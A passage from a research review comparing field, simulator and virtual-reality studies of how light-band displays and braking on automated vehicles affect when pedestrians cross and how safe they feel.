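Participants felt significantly safer with any version of the band than without one, and they trusted the vehicle more. Most of the gain came from the status message, which they said explained why nobody was driving. The intent message made the vehicle seem more intelligent and its plans clearer, and participants said it made them feel even safer. The detection message, a light that followed them across the road to imitate eye contact, added nothing to these ratings, and participants considered it a gimmick. When the band gave all three messages, people took longer to cross than with the status message alone.

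Perceived safety rose, but people did not start to cross significantly sooner. On average they set off earliest with the status and intent messages together and latest with no display, though differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Faas and colleagues also found that pedestrians differed widely in how they crossed. If some people wait for a vehicle to stop whatever it displays, a display can speed up only the others, which shrinks the average gain.

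### Early and late braking in Braunschweig

Lau and colleagues varied the braking as well as the display. Forty-three people, with an average age of 34, stood beside a road 5.2 metres wide on a closed DLR test track in Braunschweig. A Mercedes van approached from their right at 30 km/h. Dark foil on the windscreen and front side windows hid the driver, and a dummy antenna on the roof made the van look automated. Only one person saw through the deception, compared with nine of 20 in Delft.

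The van yielded either early or late:

- With early yielding, it began to brake 27.5 metres away and slowed at 1.73 m/s², which took 4.8 seconds.
- With late yielding, it kept its speed until it was 20 metres away and then slowed at 2.77 m/s², which took 3 seconds.

Either way, the vehicle stopped 7.5 metres from the participant's crossing line. Both braking rates were gentler than the 3.5 m/s² used in the 2019 headset experiment, because the team did not want to frighten anyone.

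A cyan light band under the windscreen either stayed off, glowed steadily to show that the van was driving itself, or glowed and then pulsed to show that it was yielding. The pulse always started when the van was 27.5 metres away, at the same time as the early braking and 0.9 seconds before the late braking. A roadside laser scanner tracked the van and the pedestrian and triggered the pulse.

The researchers explained the light band and gave each participant five practice encounters. Participants had to cross as soon as they recognised that the vehicle was going to yield. They then encountered each of the six combinations of display and braking once, plus two vans that drove past with the band off. They wore ear muffs so that they would not hear the electric van slowing down.

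| Outcome | No display | Steady band (status) | Pulsing band (status and yielding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing initiation time, early yielding | 3.06 s | 3.2 s | 1.96 s |
| Crossing initiation time, late yielding | 1.94 s | 2.1 s | 1.08 s |
| Late yielding, timed from the 27.5-metre mark | 2.8 s | 3.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Van's speed when the average person set off, early / late yielding | 11 / 11 km/h | 10 / 9 km/h | 18 / 19 km/h |
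| Perceived safety during the crossing (1 to 7) | 5.21 | 4.99 | 6.01 |
| Perceived safety of the van's behaviour (1 to 7) | 4.88 | 4.42 | 5.73 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.07 | 4.74 | 5.53 |
| Pleasantness of the encounter (1 to 9) | 6.53 | 5.09 | 7.41 |

The times from the 27.5-metre mark and the van's speeds can be calculated from the reported averages if the van braked evenly. The steady band's initiation times and the trust rating without a display can be calculated from other averages in the paper.

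Averaged over both kinds of braking, people started to cross 1.52 seconds after the van began to brake when the band pulsed, compared with 2.50 seconds when there was no display (partial eta squared = .65). The steady band did not significantly change this time. Neither the display nor the kind of braking affected how long people then took to cross.

Starting to cross about a second sooner also shortens the van's wait. Crossing the road takes four seconds at an ordinary walking pace. With early yielding, the average pedestrian would reach the far side 2.2 seconds after the van had stopped if it had no display, and 1.1 seconds after if it had the pulsing band.

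### The effect of the starting event

The timing of the braking seems to have had an even larger effect than the display. People set off 1.71 seconds after late braking began and 2.75 seconds after early braking began (partial eta squared = .85). Lau and colleagues had predicted that people would set off sooner after early braking, because it gives them more notice.

Most of this difference comes from when the timing started. The team timed each crossing from the moment the van began to brake, and late braking began 0.9 seconds further into the approach. If timing starts when the van is 27.5 metres away in both cases, people who saw the pulsing band set off after 1.96 seconds with early braking and 1.98 seconds with late braking. Without a display, the times were 3.06 and 2.84 seconds.

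Lau and colleagues explain their result by arguing that people recognise hard braking close by faster than gentle braking further away because it is easier to see. This fits the trials without a display, in which people responded to late braking about a second faster than to early braking. But pedestrians at the kerb benefit only if they can leave sooner, and even with its later start, the harder braking let them leave 0.2 seconds sooner than the early braking did.

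Earlier research on early braking gave mixed results. Lau and colleagues cite an experiment by Ackermann and colleagues (2019) in which people pressed a button when they noticed a vehicle change speed. They noticed faster when it braked early. In a virtual reality experiment by Fuest and colleagues (2020), people preferred a vehicle that braked from 25 metres to one that braked from 16, but they took longer to recognise the intention of the vehicle that braked earlier. *Automated vehicles in urban traffic*, another virtual reality experiment, tested six approach strategies with and without a display. The display clearly shortened the time people took to start crossing, while the distance at which the vehicle began to brake had a mixed effect.

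Without a display, people set off, on average, when the van had slowed to about 11 km/h, whether it had braked early or late. With the pulsing band, they set off when it was still doing 18 or 19 km/h. People without a display may have waited for the van to become slow, and the pulse may have made them willing to walk in front of a faster one. These averages can't show what any one person was waiting for.

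### People who set off before the van braked

In the late-yielding trials with the pulsing band, seven of the 43 participants acted on the light alone, starting to cross before the van began to brake. The van began braking 0.9 seconds after the first pulse started, and each pulse took about 1.5 seconds, so these participants started crossing before they had seen a full pulse.

The van was then between 20 and 27.5 metres away and still travelling at 30 km/h. If it had not braked, it would have arrived in 2.4 to 3.3 seconds, while a pedestrian at ordinary walking pace would have needed four seconds to cross. The same risk appeared when people pressed the button early in the 2019 headset experiment, but here they walked.

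Lau and colleagues name overtrust as a question for future research. Their trial could not measure it because the pulse never appeared on a van that kept going, so trusting it was never a mistake. The band was off on both vans that failed to yield and on the non-yielding van in the practice encounters.

By the same logic, a steady band was also a reliable sign that the van would stop, but participants did not use it as one, since they set off no sooner than when the band was off. They seem to have taken the steady light to mean what the researchers had told them it meant, and to have used the van's movement to judge whether it would stop.

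### Perceived safety and trust

Both measures of perceived safety were higher with the pulsing band than with the steady band or no display. Lau and colleagues write in their abstract that people also trusted the van more with the pulsing band than with either alternative, but only the difference from the steady band was significant.

Braking early made the pulsing band more effective. With the band, trust in the van averaged 5.84 when it yielded early and 5.23 when it yielded late, and perceived safety during the crossing averaged 6.21 when it yielded early and 5.81 when it yielded late. Without a display, the kind of braking made no significant difference to either rating. The evidence that the effect of braking depended on the display is stronger for trust than for perceived safety during the crossing. Early yielding improved perceived safety a little overall, and the display did not significantly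 change the size of that improvement.

The tests do suggest that the effect of braking on the perceived safety of the van's behaviour depended on the display. However, the paper gives the same two averages, 6.21 and 5.81, for this measure as for safety during the crossing. They can't both be right for the van's behaviour, because their mean is 6.01 and that measure averaged 5.73, so the size of the effect is unclear.

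Lau and colleagues suggest that late yielding with the pulse felt worse because the message and the movement did not match. For 0.9 seconds the light meant "I am yielding" while the van drove on at full speed, and then the van braked harder than people had seen it do in the early-yielding trials. A pulse that started with the late braking would have removed this mismatch, but the team did not test one, so it is unclear whether people disliked the late braking itself or the signal coming before it.

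Crossings came soonest after the start of braking with the pulse and late yielding, but ratings were highest with the pulse and early yielding. This conflict largely disappears when crossings in both conditions are timed from the same event. People left at the same point in the van's approach in both cases, and they felt better when the van had been slowing since the pulse began.

### The steady light

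A status message raised perceived safety in the 2020 trial but lowered it in Braunschweig. People there rated the van's behaviour less safe with the steady band (4.42) than with no display (4.88) and found the encounter less pleasant.

The fall in pleasantness came almost entirely from combining the steady band with early yielding. With that band, pleasantness averaged about 3.9 out of 9 when the van yielded early and 6.3 when it yielded late. This also explains why the overall average was lower for early yielding (6.01) than for late yielding (6.69), although Lau and colleagues write that people found early yielding more pleasant overall. Early yielding was more pleasant only with the pulsing band.

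Their explanation is that participants had learned to expect a pulse from a yielding van. When the band stayed steady and the van braked gently, the light suggested that the van was not yielding, and its movement showed only slowly that it was. Hard braking made this clear sooner. The video experiment in *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* supports part of this explanation, because its viewers treated a display that failed to come on as information about what the car would do.

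The missing pulse may not be the whole explanation, because participants in the 2020 trial also saw bands with and without an intent message, and the status message alone still reassured them. People there could see that nobody seemed to be driving, and they learned why from the light. In Braunschweig, dark foil hid the driver's seat and the researchers had already introduced the van as automated, so the steady light gave people no new information. Nobody has tested whether this difference matters by showing the same status light on a vehicle with a visibly empty seat and on one with dark windows.

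### Why the two trials disagree on crossing time

In both trials, a display with a yielding message made people feel safer. The results conflict on whether it also made people cross sooner, and several differences between the trials might explain why.

Approach speed doesn't explain the difference between the trials, since both vehicles approached at 30 km/h. Braking was also similar. Based on its speed and stopping distance, the vehicle in the 2020 trial slowed at about 1.9 m/s², between the two rates used in Braunschweig. Lau and colleagues found no significant difference in the display's benefit between the two braking conditions. With the pulse, people started crossing 1.1 seconds sooner when the vehicle yielded early and 0.9 seconds sooner when it yielded late.

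If the true effect was the same in both trials, sample size can't explain why their results disagree. The 2020 trial split its 59 participants between two places, leaving roughly 30 in each. In Braunschweig, crossing initiation times had a standard deviation of about 0.8 seconds, both with the pulse and without a display. With that spread, a gain of one second in a group of 30 would be nearly five standard errors from zero, even if each person's two times were unrelated. A group that size would miss a gain of a fifth of a second, or a larger one if crossing times varied far more than in Braunschweig.

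The trials also differed in who had right of way. Lau and colleagues had the van come from the right, so the pedestrian did not have priority, and they point out that in earlier trials with real vehicles the vehicle mostly came from the left. Pedestrians with priority may start walking without waiting for a signal, so a display would make less difference. But in a hidden-driver trial on a Munich campus, published by Loew and colleagues in 2022, pedestrians had priority and still set off significantly earlier when a light band signalled yielding. Priority alone therefore does not remove the gain, though none of the hidden-driver trials described here varied priority.

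The task is a more likely explanation. Participants in Braunschweig were told to cross as soon as they recognised the van's intention, which made the crossing close to a reaction test. The team worded the instruction that way so that nobody would walk before the van braked or the band pulsed. It gave people who would normally wait for a complete stop a reason to go earlier, so the individual habits that Faas and colleagues observed were less likely to show. Pedestrians on an ordinary street get no such instruction, so the one-second gain is better evidence of how much sooner people understood the van than of how much sooner they would choose to cross.

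Training may also have contributed. Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe (2021), in *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-automated Driving Car Interaction*, argue that explaining the reasoning behind a display helps pedestrians predict what the vehicle will do and make better decisions. Unlike the other explanations, this one has some experimental support from crossing times. In a 2020 BMW simulator study that Lau and colleagues cite, different displays did not change when people started crossing, but instructions on what the displays meant made them start earlier.

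Experience can have some of the same effect. In *Pedestrians’ Crossing Decisions While Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, 21 people took part in three sessions on a controlled site and held a button whenever they felt safe to cross. As they gained experience, they felt safer crossing close to a yielding vehicle if its display gave status, detection and yielding messages. Lau and colleagues cite a study in which people understood a light band after at most three encounters, so five practice runs were probably more than enough to teach it.

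These explanations are all consistent with the agreement on perceived safety. A display can reassure pedestrians who still wait for the vehicle to stop, because they know while waiting that it will. Shortening the wait is harder, because pedestrians must be willing to act on the display before the vehicle's movement makes clear that it is stopping.

### Harder braking from 50 km/h

Dey, Matviienko and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating the intention of an automated vehicle to pedestrians*, tested much stronger braking on a real vehicle. The distances and rates that Lau and colleagues report for this experiment imply an approach speed of about 50 km/h. The vehicle always stopped 5 metres from the participant, but it got there in three ways:

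| Braking | Where it began | How the vehicle slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 45 m | Evenly over 40 m, at 2.4 m/s² |
| Early | 45 m | Hard over 16 m, at 5.17 m/s², then a slow roll to the stopping point |
| Aggressive | 24 m | Hard over 19 m, at 5.17 m/s² |

With early braking, the vehicle would still have been travelling at about 19 km/h when the hard phase ended, 29 metres from the participant. With aggressive braking, it started to slow when it was only 1.7 seconds from the participant.

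The light band was off, steady or signalling a yield. Participants reported how willing they were to cross but did not cross. They were more willing when the yielding signal came with gentle or early braking than with aggressive braking or none. The signal helped most when the vehicle was slow enough not to be an obvious threat but fast enough to leave doubt about whether it would stop. The slow roll after early braking seems to fit this case, because the vehicle had clearly slowed but kept coming.

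The displays in the 2019 headset experiment also helped mostly in the middle of the approach. In Braunschweig, the pulse prompted people to step out when the van was travelling at 18 or 19 km/h, which is also in the range where pedestrians are unsure whether to cross.

Tian, Luo and Tan (2025), in *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*, found something similar with a text display. In their study, 23 people in their twenties watched videos of a car that approached at 50 km/h and stopped. The car braked gently and evenly, aggressively, or gently at first and hard at the end. In half the videos, a panel above the grille lit up with "Please cross" in Chinese. Viewers swiped up or down on a tablet as their willingness to cross changed.

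The text significantly raised willingness to cross starting three seconds before the car stopped when it braked gently or in the mixed style, and two seconds before when it braked aggressively. Viewers also reported less anxiety and less risk with the text, whatever the braking style. Tian and colleagues suggest that the effect came later with aggressive braking because people find text hard to read on a fast car. The display helped a great deal with the mixed style. Viewers said the car's first slowing made them expect it to stop, but it then kept up a fairly high speed, which left them unsure.

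The overall statistics in the 2025 paper are not reliable as printed. For example, the main test of the display gives a p-value of about .01, not the reported value below .001. The second-by-second comparisons are more reliable because the differences in the last two seconds are mostly large. The car stopped right where the viewer was supposed to be standing, which may have made people warier than a stop several metres short would have.

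Times measured with video are not directly comparable to times measured on a real road. *Comparison of Methods to Evaluate the Influence of an Automated Vehicle’s Driving* reports that how quickly and how accurately people recognised a vehicle's intention differed between its hidden-driver, virtual reality and video set-ups. So the 2025 experiment is stronger evidence that a display can help when braking is ambiguous than of how many seconds it saves.

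Tian and colleagues also cite Bindschädel, Krems and Kiesel (2022) for the finding that displays make people feel safer and more confident when they cross. That work concerns vehicles that deliberately tilt their bodies to communicate with pedestrians. Tilting is an unusual signal because it resembles the way a car's nose dips during braking, so it is partly a display and partly vehicle motion.

### Can a display make up for hard braking?

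The displays in the 2025 experiment and the Braunschweig trial seem to have had opposite effects on how much braking style mattered. In the 2025 experiment, the differences in anxiety and perceived risk between braking styles were smaller with the text display. In the Braunschweig trial, trust differed between early and late yielding only when the light band pulsed.

The difference in braking probably explains this. In the videos, aggressive braking worried people, and the text eased that worry. In Braunschweig, even the late braking was mild, so people did not mind it without a display. With the display, the pulse drew attention to when the van should have been slowing, and people rated the van lower when it did not slow at once.

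Tian and colleagues conclude that displays would let automated vehicles brake in whatever way suits their passengers without upsetting pedestrians. The Braunschweig ratings are a reason to be cautious about this conclusion. If a manufacturer made its vehicles brake later because they had displays, crossing times would stay about the same, but pedestrians would trust the vehicles somewhat less. The light would also be the only evidence that the vehicle will stop for a longer part of its approach.

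### When the light and the movement disagree

The trials found different behaviour in that period. Dey and colleagues found that when the display's message contradicted the vehicle's movement, pedestrians relied on the movement and did not trust the display blindly. In Braunschweig, seven people walked before the van had slowed at all, which Lau and colleagues report matches an online experiment their group published in 2022.

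The speeds may account for part of the difference. When a vehicle signals that it is yielding but keeps coming at 50 km/h, the contradiction is hard to ignore, whereas the van in Braunschweig was travelling at 30 km/h and its band had been pulsing for less than a second. The Braunschweig participants had also practised with a pulse that was always right, and their task rewarded a quick response to it.

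Average willingness to cross can fall when a car fails to slow, even if a minority of people would still step out. At the first failure in Leeds, about a third of the participants were on the road, but an average would have suggested healthy scepticism. A willingness scale doesn't show this kind of mistake unless the researchers report how many people were at the top of it.

The 2021 experiment could include a false signal on a real vehicle because participants only said how willing they were to cross. In the Braunschweig trial, participants actually walked, and Lau and colleagues told them in advance that some vans would not stop, so that nobody would step out in front of one. No hidden-driver trial described here has shown a false yielding signal to people who were free to cross.

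## One light band tested in simulators, with a hidden driver and on a self-driving car

Light bands reassured people in Gothenburg but not in Chemnitz, and because each team built its own display, either the lights or the trials could be responsible. The European research project interACT, which ended in 2020, reduced that ambiguity. Its partners designed a cyan light band and tested closely related versions of it in simulators, on a car with a hidden driver and on a self-driving car. The results still disagree, so differences between displays alone can't explain why trials reach different conclusions.

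### The project and its display

The partners included BMW, Fiat's research centre, the lamp maker Hella, the German Aerospace Center, the Technical University of Munich and the University of Leeds. *Designing cooperative interaction of automated vehicles in mixed traffic environments* (Schieben, Wilbrink and colleagues, 2020) describes how they began by watching ordinary traffic in Germany, Greece and the UK. They recorded 100 hours of video and laser scans and interviewed more than 150 pedestrians. Pedestrians relied mainly on how vehicles moved and used gestures mostly in slow, ambiguous situations. In congested traffic, drivers often let others in at low speed, but rarely did so above a threshold between 25 and 35 km/h.

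The partners decided to use a display only in situations where road users need to interact. They developed three versions:

- The intent band pulsed slowly along its whole length, once every two and a half seconds, to signal "I am giving way".
- The detection band lit up only in a short section, which pointed towards the pedestrian and moved with them to signal "I have seen you".
- The third version combined the intent band with a signal lamp, whose beam only the pedestrian it was aimed at could see.

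Early tests suggested that people would not easily guess what the slow pulse meant. *Testing external HMI designs for automated vehicles* (Schieben, Wilbrink and colleagues, 2019) summarises eight simulator studies from the project. In one, 20 people in Leeds compared ten signals in pairs. They chose flashing headlights as the best signal for "I am giving way" and the slow pulse as the best for "I am in automated mode", but the project used the pulse for giving way.

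In another of the eight studies, 30 people at BMW pressed a button when they recognised what a virtual car was going to do. The band was white in this version. A slow pulse helped them recognise that the car would yield, but a fast pulse made it harder to recognise that it was about to go first. Some people may have taken any pulsing light as a sign that the car would yield.

### The Leeds simulator

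*Learning to interpret novel eHMI* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2022) compared the intent band with flashing headlights. Forty people walked across a virtual lane 3.5 metres wide in the Leeds CAVE simulator. Two cars came from the right, two to five seconds apart, at 40, 48 or 56 km/h, and participants crossed between them if they felt comfortable. Lee and colleagues later put both signals on a car that was sometimes slowing only for a queue.

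In half of the 144 trials, the second car started to brake 38.5 metres away and stopped 2.5 metres short of the participant. Half of these braking cars had a display, which came on as the braking began. Twenty participants saw the band and the other 20 saw the headlights. Nobody explained either signal to them.

The researchers measured crossing initiation time from the moment the rear of the first car had passed. The table shows how much sooner people set off when the braking car had a display than when it had none. The figures for each block are calculated from the paper's average times for every speed and gap, and the bottom row is as reported.

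| Trials | Gain with the light band | Gain with flashing headlights |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 0.04 s | 1.43 s |
| Second block | 0.26 s | 0.89 s |
| Third block | 0.27 s | 0.95 s |
| All blocks | 0.21 s | 1.10 s |

The band made almost no difference in the first block, when each person saw it 12 times. Headlights made people cross sooner from the start, but their advantage then shrank because people also learned to cross sooner in front of braking cars that had no display. In the headlight group, the average time people took to start crossing in front of cars without a display fell from about 3.3 seconds in the first block to 2.5 in the third.

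Even the small gain from the band is uncertain. If the reported spread of 0.60 seconds describes differences between the 20 participants, the average gain is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero. Lee, Madigan and colleagues tested each of the 12 combinations of speed and gap separately, and the band made a significant difference in one. In *Go Ahead, Please!* (2022), which summarises the project's evaluation report, Loew and colleagues write that people in the Leeds study crossed significantly sooner with a display on. The headlights clearly had this effect, but the evidence for the band alone is weak.

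The headlights made a significant difference in six of the 12 combinations. These were the six in which the second car was no more than about 45 metres behind the first. Since the display came on at 38.5 metres, people facing a longer gap could decide before it lit up. The same thing happened in the Portuguese headset experiment.

To compare how visible the two displays were, the team added a block in which participants pressed a button as soon as they noticed the display. On average, they pressed it when the car was 31.3 metres away with the headlights and 27.8 metres away with the band. A car braking as these did takes 0.3 to 0.4 seconds to travel between those points. The headlights led people to cross 0.9 seconds sooner than the band did, so visibility can account for less than half of the difference. Lee, Madigan and colleagues attribute the rest to the familiarity of the flash. They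 warn that the distances may be different on a street, because a projected image does not give off light as real lamps do.

After each crossing, participants rated how much they agreed that they had felt safe, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 3.44 with the band and 3.30 without it, and 3.38 with the headlights and 3.36 without them. The researchers tested only whether the two displays differed in their effect on these ratings, and found no difference. The band's gain of 0.13 points is more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real, though very small. The headlights changed behaviour much more than the band did, but made people feel hardly any safer.

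### Explanation in the BMW simulator

BMW tested all three versions of the display in the 2020 simulator study described earlier. Crossing times did not differ between displays until researchers explained the displays to participants. According to Loew and colleagues, the improvement in crossing times then came with the intent band. Perceived safety was high in every group, including the control group, which saw no display, so displays had little room to raise it.

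Drivers also seem to need some practice with the displays. In a BMW driving simulator study that Schieben and colleagues describe in their 2019 overview, 60 people drove through eight traffic situations with an automated car. The displays did not change how quickly drivers crossed the car's path or make the situation clearer overall, but in the second half of the trials drivers found the intent band and the signal lamp clearer than no display.

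A third simulator study, at the German Aerospace Center, tested whether a display makes pedestrians less careful. Sixty-two people pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. When the automated car had a display, they decided earlier and felt more certain, but they checked for oncoming traffic just as often. However, in *Automated Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, Yang (2024) analysed head movements from another interACT experiment in the Leeds simulator and found that people turned their heads less when the car had a display. Yang thinks this is because the display made the decision easier. It could also mean that people looked around less before stepping out, which matters more on a street with other traffic.

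### A hidden driver on a test track

The Technical University of Munich tested the same three designs on a track, using a car with a hidden driver. The time people took to start crossing and to recognise the car's intention did not differ significantly between the displays. Most participants preferred a car with a display to one without. They ranked the intent band first and the detection band a close second, and only a few noticed the signal lamp.

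In their summary of this trial, Loew and colleagues compare the displays' crossing initiation times with one another but not with those for a car without a display, so the summary provides no evidence on whether the band shortened them. It does suggest that it matters little whether the display means "I am giving way" or "I have seen you", as the BMW simulator study had found for people who were given no explanation.

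### A self-driving Jeep near Turin

In *Pedestrians' perceptions of automated vehicle movements and light-based eHMIs*, Horn, Madigan and colleagues (2023) used a Jeep Renegade that braked automatically. It had laser scanners at the front and rear, and Fiat's research centre had equipped it with the project's planning software. When the system detected a pedestrian in a marked area beside the track, it slowed the car and switched on the display. A safety driver sat behind the wheel, ready to take over in an emergency.

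The Jeep approached from the participant's left at no more than about 13 km/h. Its light band ran along the bottom of the windscreen, and the team put a dark cover on the bonnet to make the cyan light stand out in daylight. The detection version lit a section 35 centimetres wide.

Participants began each trial looking away from the car. When it was about 10, 15 or 20 metres away, an experimenter told them to step forward into the marked area and face the car. They then raised an arm, without crossing, as soon as they felt safe to cross, noticed the car braking or saw the display, depending on the trial. The trials about crossing came first so that the other questions would not draw attention to the display or the braking. Nobody told participants what the lights meant.

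The paper reports 20 participants in its abstract but 24, aged 24 to 62, in its methods section. Two had no usable video, and gaps in the satellite positioning data removed some trials for others. As a result, the statistical tests of crossing, braking and visibility used data from 17 to 21 people, while the safety ratings came from all 24. All the participants worked for the company that had built the car, though none was an expert in automated driving.

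Neither version of the display significantly changed when people felt safe to cross, at any of the three distances (p = .53, .28 and .78). The displays did not help them notice the braking sooner either. Horn and colleagues timed both responses from the moment the Jeep began to brake. In the 20-metre trials, the Jeep had not yet started to slow down when most people signalled that they would cross.

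Participants saw the lights, and noticed the detection band from significantly further away than the intent band when they stepped forward at 15 or 20 metres. At 10 metres the difference was in the same direction but narrowly missed the team's stricter significance threshold (p = .023 against .02). Horn and colleagues plot these distances but don't list the averages. They had expected the larger intent band to be more visible, and suggest that the smaller detection band stood out because it moved across a black strip. Nobody faced the car until it was about 20 metres away, so the trial can't show the greatest distance at which the band is visible, and these distances aren't comparable with the Leeds figure of 27.8 metres.

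After each crossing trial, participants rated from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that they had felt safe:

| Approximate distance of the car when the participant stepped forward | No display | Intent band | Detection band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 8.88 | 8.92 | 8.88 |
| 15 m | 9.38 | 9.29 | 9.00 |
| 20 m | 9.21 | 9.33 | 9.33 |

None of these differences is significant. The averages were already so close to 10 that a display could hardly have raised them. Participants' confidence in their decisions was equally high and did not depend on the display either.

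The published ratings are less favourable to the detection band than the project's earlier presentation of the trial. Tango (2020), a researcher at Fiat's research centre, states in the slides *Designing interaction of automated vehicles for mixed traffic environment* that the band improved ratings of the car's speed and stopping behaviour and may lead to greater confidence and comfort. In both the slides and the later article, the car's speed and distance affected crossing decisions far more than either display did.

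Horn and colleagues also write that participants rated both designs highly, but on a standard usability questionnaire, where 68 out of 100 is about average, the intent band scored 68 and the detection band 66.

Participants often mistook the intent band for a detection message. When asked what it meant, 13 of the 24 said the car had detected them, five mentioned braking and four said it was safe to cross. For the detection band, 14 said the car had detected them or their position, and one participant compared the band to an eye.

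### A walk around the Munich campus

In a trial published in 2022, Loew and colleagues used a BMW i3s with the light band running around its body. The driver and a colleague who operated the display hid under seat covers. Thirty people, mostly students and aged 25 on average, thought they were testing how accurately a smartphone could track their position. They walked a fixed route on the university's grounds, among other road users, and stopped at marked points until an experimenter sent them on. This let the team time their arrival at two crossing points so that they met the car.

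Each participant met the car 12 times, three times with each version of the display and three times without one. The car came from the right at 20 km/h. When it was seven metres from the participant, it began to brake and the display came on. Loew and colleagues measured the time from that moment until the participant began the step into the road. The table gives the averages.

| Display | Crossing initiation time | Difference from no display | Significant? |
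|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 s | – | – |
| Intent band | 1.41 s | −0.89 s | Yes (p = .002) |
| Detection band | 1.71 s | −0.59 s | No |
| Intent band and signal lamp | 1.54 s | −0.76 s | Yes (p = .031) |

The overall effect was large by the usual measure (partial eta squared = .23). The three displays did not differ significantly from one another, so the result does not show that the intent band works better than the detection band. Of the 29 people whose data the team kept, 27 noticed both bands but only 13 noticed the lamp, and three thought the lamp was a camera.

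If the distances in the paper are right, the car stopped just over a second after it began to brake, and the average participant started crossing only after it had stopped, even with the intent band. The display would then have shortened the time people waited in front of a stationary car, as it did in the Braunschweig headset experiment with two vehicles. In interviews, people mentioned the car's braking 16 times and the display 11 times as the reason they had known what the car would do.

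The comparison uses only half of the planned data because the two crossing points turned out to differ, and encounters at one went too badly for the team to use the recordings. Parked lorries, cars pulling in and out and other pedestrians also disrupted the trial. The team excluded one participant who paid no attention to traffic. Judging by the statistical test, 23 people had complete data.

The car stopped every time, which Loew and colleagues count as a limitation because people could learn to cross whatever the display showed. They would then wait less in front of a car without a display, which would make the displays look less useful. Because the car always stopped, the trial also provides no evidence about whether people trust the band too much.

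The campus trial can't show whether the band made people feel safer, because participants rated their confidence when interacting with the car only for the three displays, not for the car without one. On a scale of 1 to 5, the averages were 4.24 for the intent band, 4.28 for the detection band and 3.90 for the band with the lamp, and they did not differ significantly. Loew and colleagues suggest that displays gave people a sense of safety whatever their design. But the ratings would look the same if people had felt just as safe without a display, as participants did in Turin. Participants also gave their ratings at the end, after the researchers had explained the displays and revealed that a person had been driving.

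### Why the results differ

CORDIS, the European Commission's information service for research projects, concludes that interACT's solutions could make encounters with automated vehicles safer and easier to understand. The five tests only partly support this.

| Test | Vehicle | Displays explained first? | Effect on when people crossed, or said they would | Perceived safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
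| Leeds simulator | Virtual, 40 to 56 km/h | No | Intent band 0.21 s sooner, headlights 1.10 s sooner | Slightly higher with the band |
| BMW simulator | Virtual | In one part of the study | Sooner with the intent band, but only after an explanation | High with and without a display |
| Munich test track | Real, hidden driver | – | No difference between displays | – |
| Turin test track | Real, self-driving, about 13 km/h | No | No effect | High with and without a display |
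| Munich campus | Real, hidden driver, 20 km/h | No | Intent band 0.89 s sooner, band with lamp 0.76 s sooner | Rated only for the displays |

Speed and distance probably explain most of the contrast between Turin and the campus. At 13 km/h, a car takes 5.5 seconds to arrive from 20 metres away and 4.2 seconds from 15 metres. A pedestrian needs about 2.7 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide, so people in those trials could have crossed safely even if the Jeep had never braked, and they did not need a display to show that it would. On the campus, a car doing 20 km/h was seven metres from the participant when its display came on, or 1.3 seconds away. Nobody could cross safely unless it stopped, so a sign that it was stopping was useful.

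This agrees with Kooijman and colleagues' headset experiment, in which displays made people leave sooner at the shorter gap but not at the longer one. Horn and colleagues also suspect that the Jeep was too slow for a difference to appear. *Learning a Simple Directional eHMI* (2026), a headset study of how pedestrians learn a new display, likewise cautions at the outset that displays are not necessary or helpful in every encounter.

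The 10-metre trials in Turin fit this explanation less well. The Jeep was then 2.8 seconds away, which is barely enough time to cross, and the display still made no difference. But participants stepped forward at distances that varied by four or five metres within each condition, so some had more time. A slow car that is already close may also brake obviously enough that people don't need the light.

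The task may also have contributed. Raising an arm doesn't commit a person to crossing, so people who would hesitate at a kerb may have done it readily, leaving less hesitation for a display to remove. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the 2019 headset experiment only pressed a button and displays still affected them. But those participants could watch each car from 90 metres away, whereas people in Turin turned round to find a car 10 to 20 metres away and had to judge its speed, braking and lights all at once.

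Participants in Turin also had less need of a display for reassurance. They worked for the company that had built the Jeep, knew that a safety driver could intervene, and could see that person at the wheel. The BMW in Munich appeared to have nobody in it. In Turin, unlike in the 2020 trial by Faas and colleagues, the light did not have to explain an empty driver's seat.

Daylight is a weaker explanation, because Horn and colleagues' participants could see both bands at every distance tested, at least when their task was to look for them. But the Jeep's band covered only the bottom of the windscreen, while the BMW's ran around the car. Five people on the campus said the intent band was easy to understand partly because of the size of the lit area. People who can find a light when they look for it may still not notice it while they are watching the car's speed.

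Whether people were told what the band meant explains the simulator results better than the road results. The unexplained band had no effect at first in Leeds and no measurable effect at BMW, where explaining it then produced a gain. On the campus, nobody explained the band, but people still crossed sooner with it. They may have learned its meaning quickly because every car with a lit band stopped for them. The same was true in Leeds, but there the light came on much further away, where it was harder to see and many people had already decided whether to cross. On the campus, the light came on when the car was seven metres away and starting to brake hard, so it may have needed no explanation.

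The Turin trial was also small, so its finding of no effect is weaker evidence against displays than it seems. The campus results imply that the gain from the intent band varied by about one second from person to person. With that much variation, a trial of 17 to 20 participants has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.7 seconds, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Detecting a gain of 0.2 seconds, as in the Leeds simulator, would take about 200 participants. The times in Turin may have varied even more. The Jeep controlled its own braking, so the researchers had to work out the starting event afterwards from its speed record, and each person did only one crossing trial for each combination of display and distance.

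## The Alcalá crossing experiment with a self-driving car

At the University of Alcalá, near Madrid, people walked across a real zebra crossing while a self-driving car approached. The Jeep in Turin also drove itself, but participants there only raised an arm instead of stepping in front of it. Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues described the Alcalá trial in a 2023 preprint, *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, and in a 2024 journal article of the same name that used stricter statistics. The team later rebuilt the same street, car and display in virtual reality.

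The car drove along a single lane at 30 km/h and always stopped at the edge of the crossing, even if the pedestrian stayed on the pavement. It braked in one of two ways:

- With gentle braking, it started 40 metres before its stopping point and slowed at 0.86 m/s², which took 9.6 seconds.
- With aggressive braking, it started 20 metres before that point and slowed at 1.73 m/s², which took 4.8 seconds.

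A strip of lamps on the front bumper either stayed off or lit up, glowing red while the car kept its speed and green once it was braking. The researchers showed participants the colours beforehand and explained that green meant the car had detected something in its path and was acting accordingly, but not that it would stop. A safety driver sat behind the lowered sun visor and a supervisor sat in the back. Participants knew both were there and that the driver would step in only in an emergency.

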